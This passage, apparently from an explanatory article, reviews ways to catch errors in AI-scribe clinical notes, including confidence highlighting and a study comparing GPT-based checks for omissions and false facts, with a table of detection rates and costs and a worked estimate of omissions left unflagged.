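Software can also highlight words to which the recognizer gave a low confidence score. This could draw attention to a mumbled drug name, but it fails when a wrong word gets a high score. None of the review studies described above tested whether links or highlights help people catch more errors, so a vendor who presents them as a safety feature should have to show that they do.

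The evidence is better for a second AI model that compares the note with the transcript. In the study that reported Biro's result, Fox and colleagues took complete notes and made versions with one planted error each, removing a fact in 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as the complete versions because, when their models compared 98 such notes with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 7 to 11 per note, depending on the collection.

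They then tried eight ways of asking a GPT model to check a note. It detected false facts well but omissions poorly. On single notes, the best of the eight flagged 8.3 percent of those with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones. Two versions that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged over 40 percent of notes with omissions, but also 32 percent of complete notes. Rewording the question and taking several votes didn't solve the problem.

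Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues had the model first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. This works because omissions are easier to notice when checking the note against a list than when reading the note alone.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple checks | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.04 |
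| List and check in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 |
| List and check in several stages | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

The multi-stage method also names the missing fact and grades its importance, so the doctor doesn't have to search for it. In ten cases where it disagreed with the best simple check, a physician who didn't know which method had given which answer sided with it every time. However, that physician was one of the researchers, and ten cases is a small sample.

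These checks would help a reviewer but couldn't replace one. Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the rate in the researchers' audit of three scribes. At the rates in the table, the single request would correctly flag about 57 of them and wrongly flag about 52 complete notes. Roughly 11 percent of the unflagged notes would still have an omission, compared with 15 percent of all notes before the check. A doctor who reviewed only the flagged notes would miss most of the incomplete ones. Performance on real notes may also differ, because the thresholds the researchers set on their test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

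Neither method can detect the speech recognizer's errors. Both also failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, as when the penicillin allergy was recorded only in the history of an old infection.

Hospitals could measure how much any of these aids helps by repeating the planted-error test with their own staff. They could put known errors into draft notes from simulated visits and count how many the doctors correct with and without the aid. Vendors could publish the share of errors that doctors catch when using their products, which would be far more useful to buyers than a promise that a clinician reviews every note.
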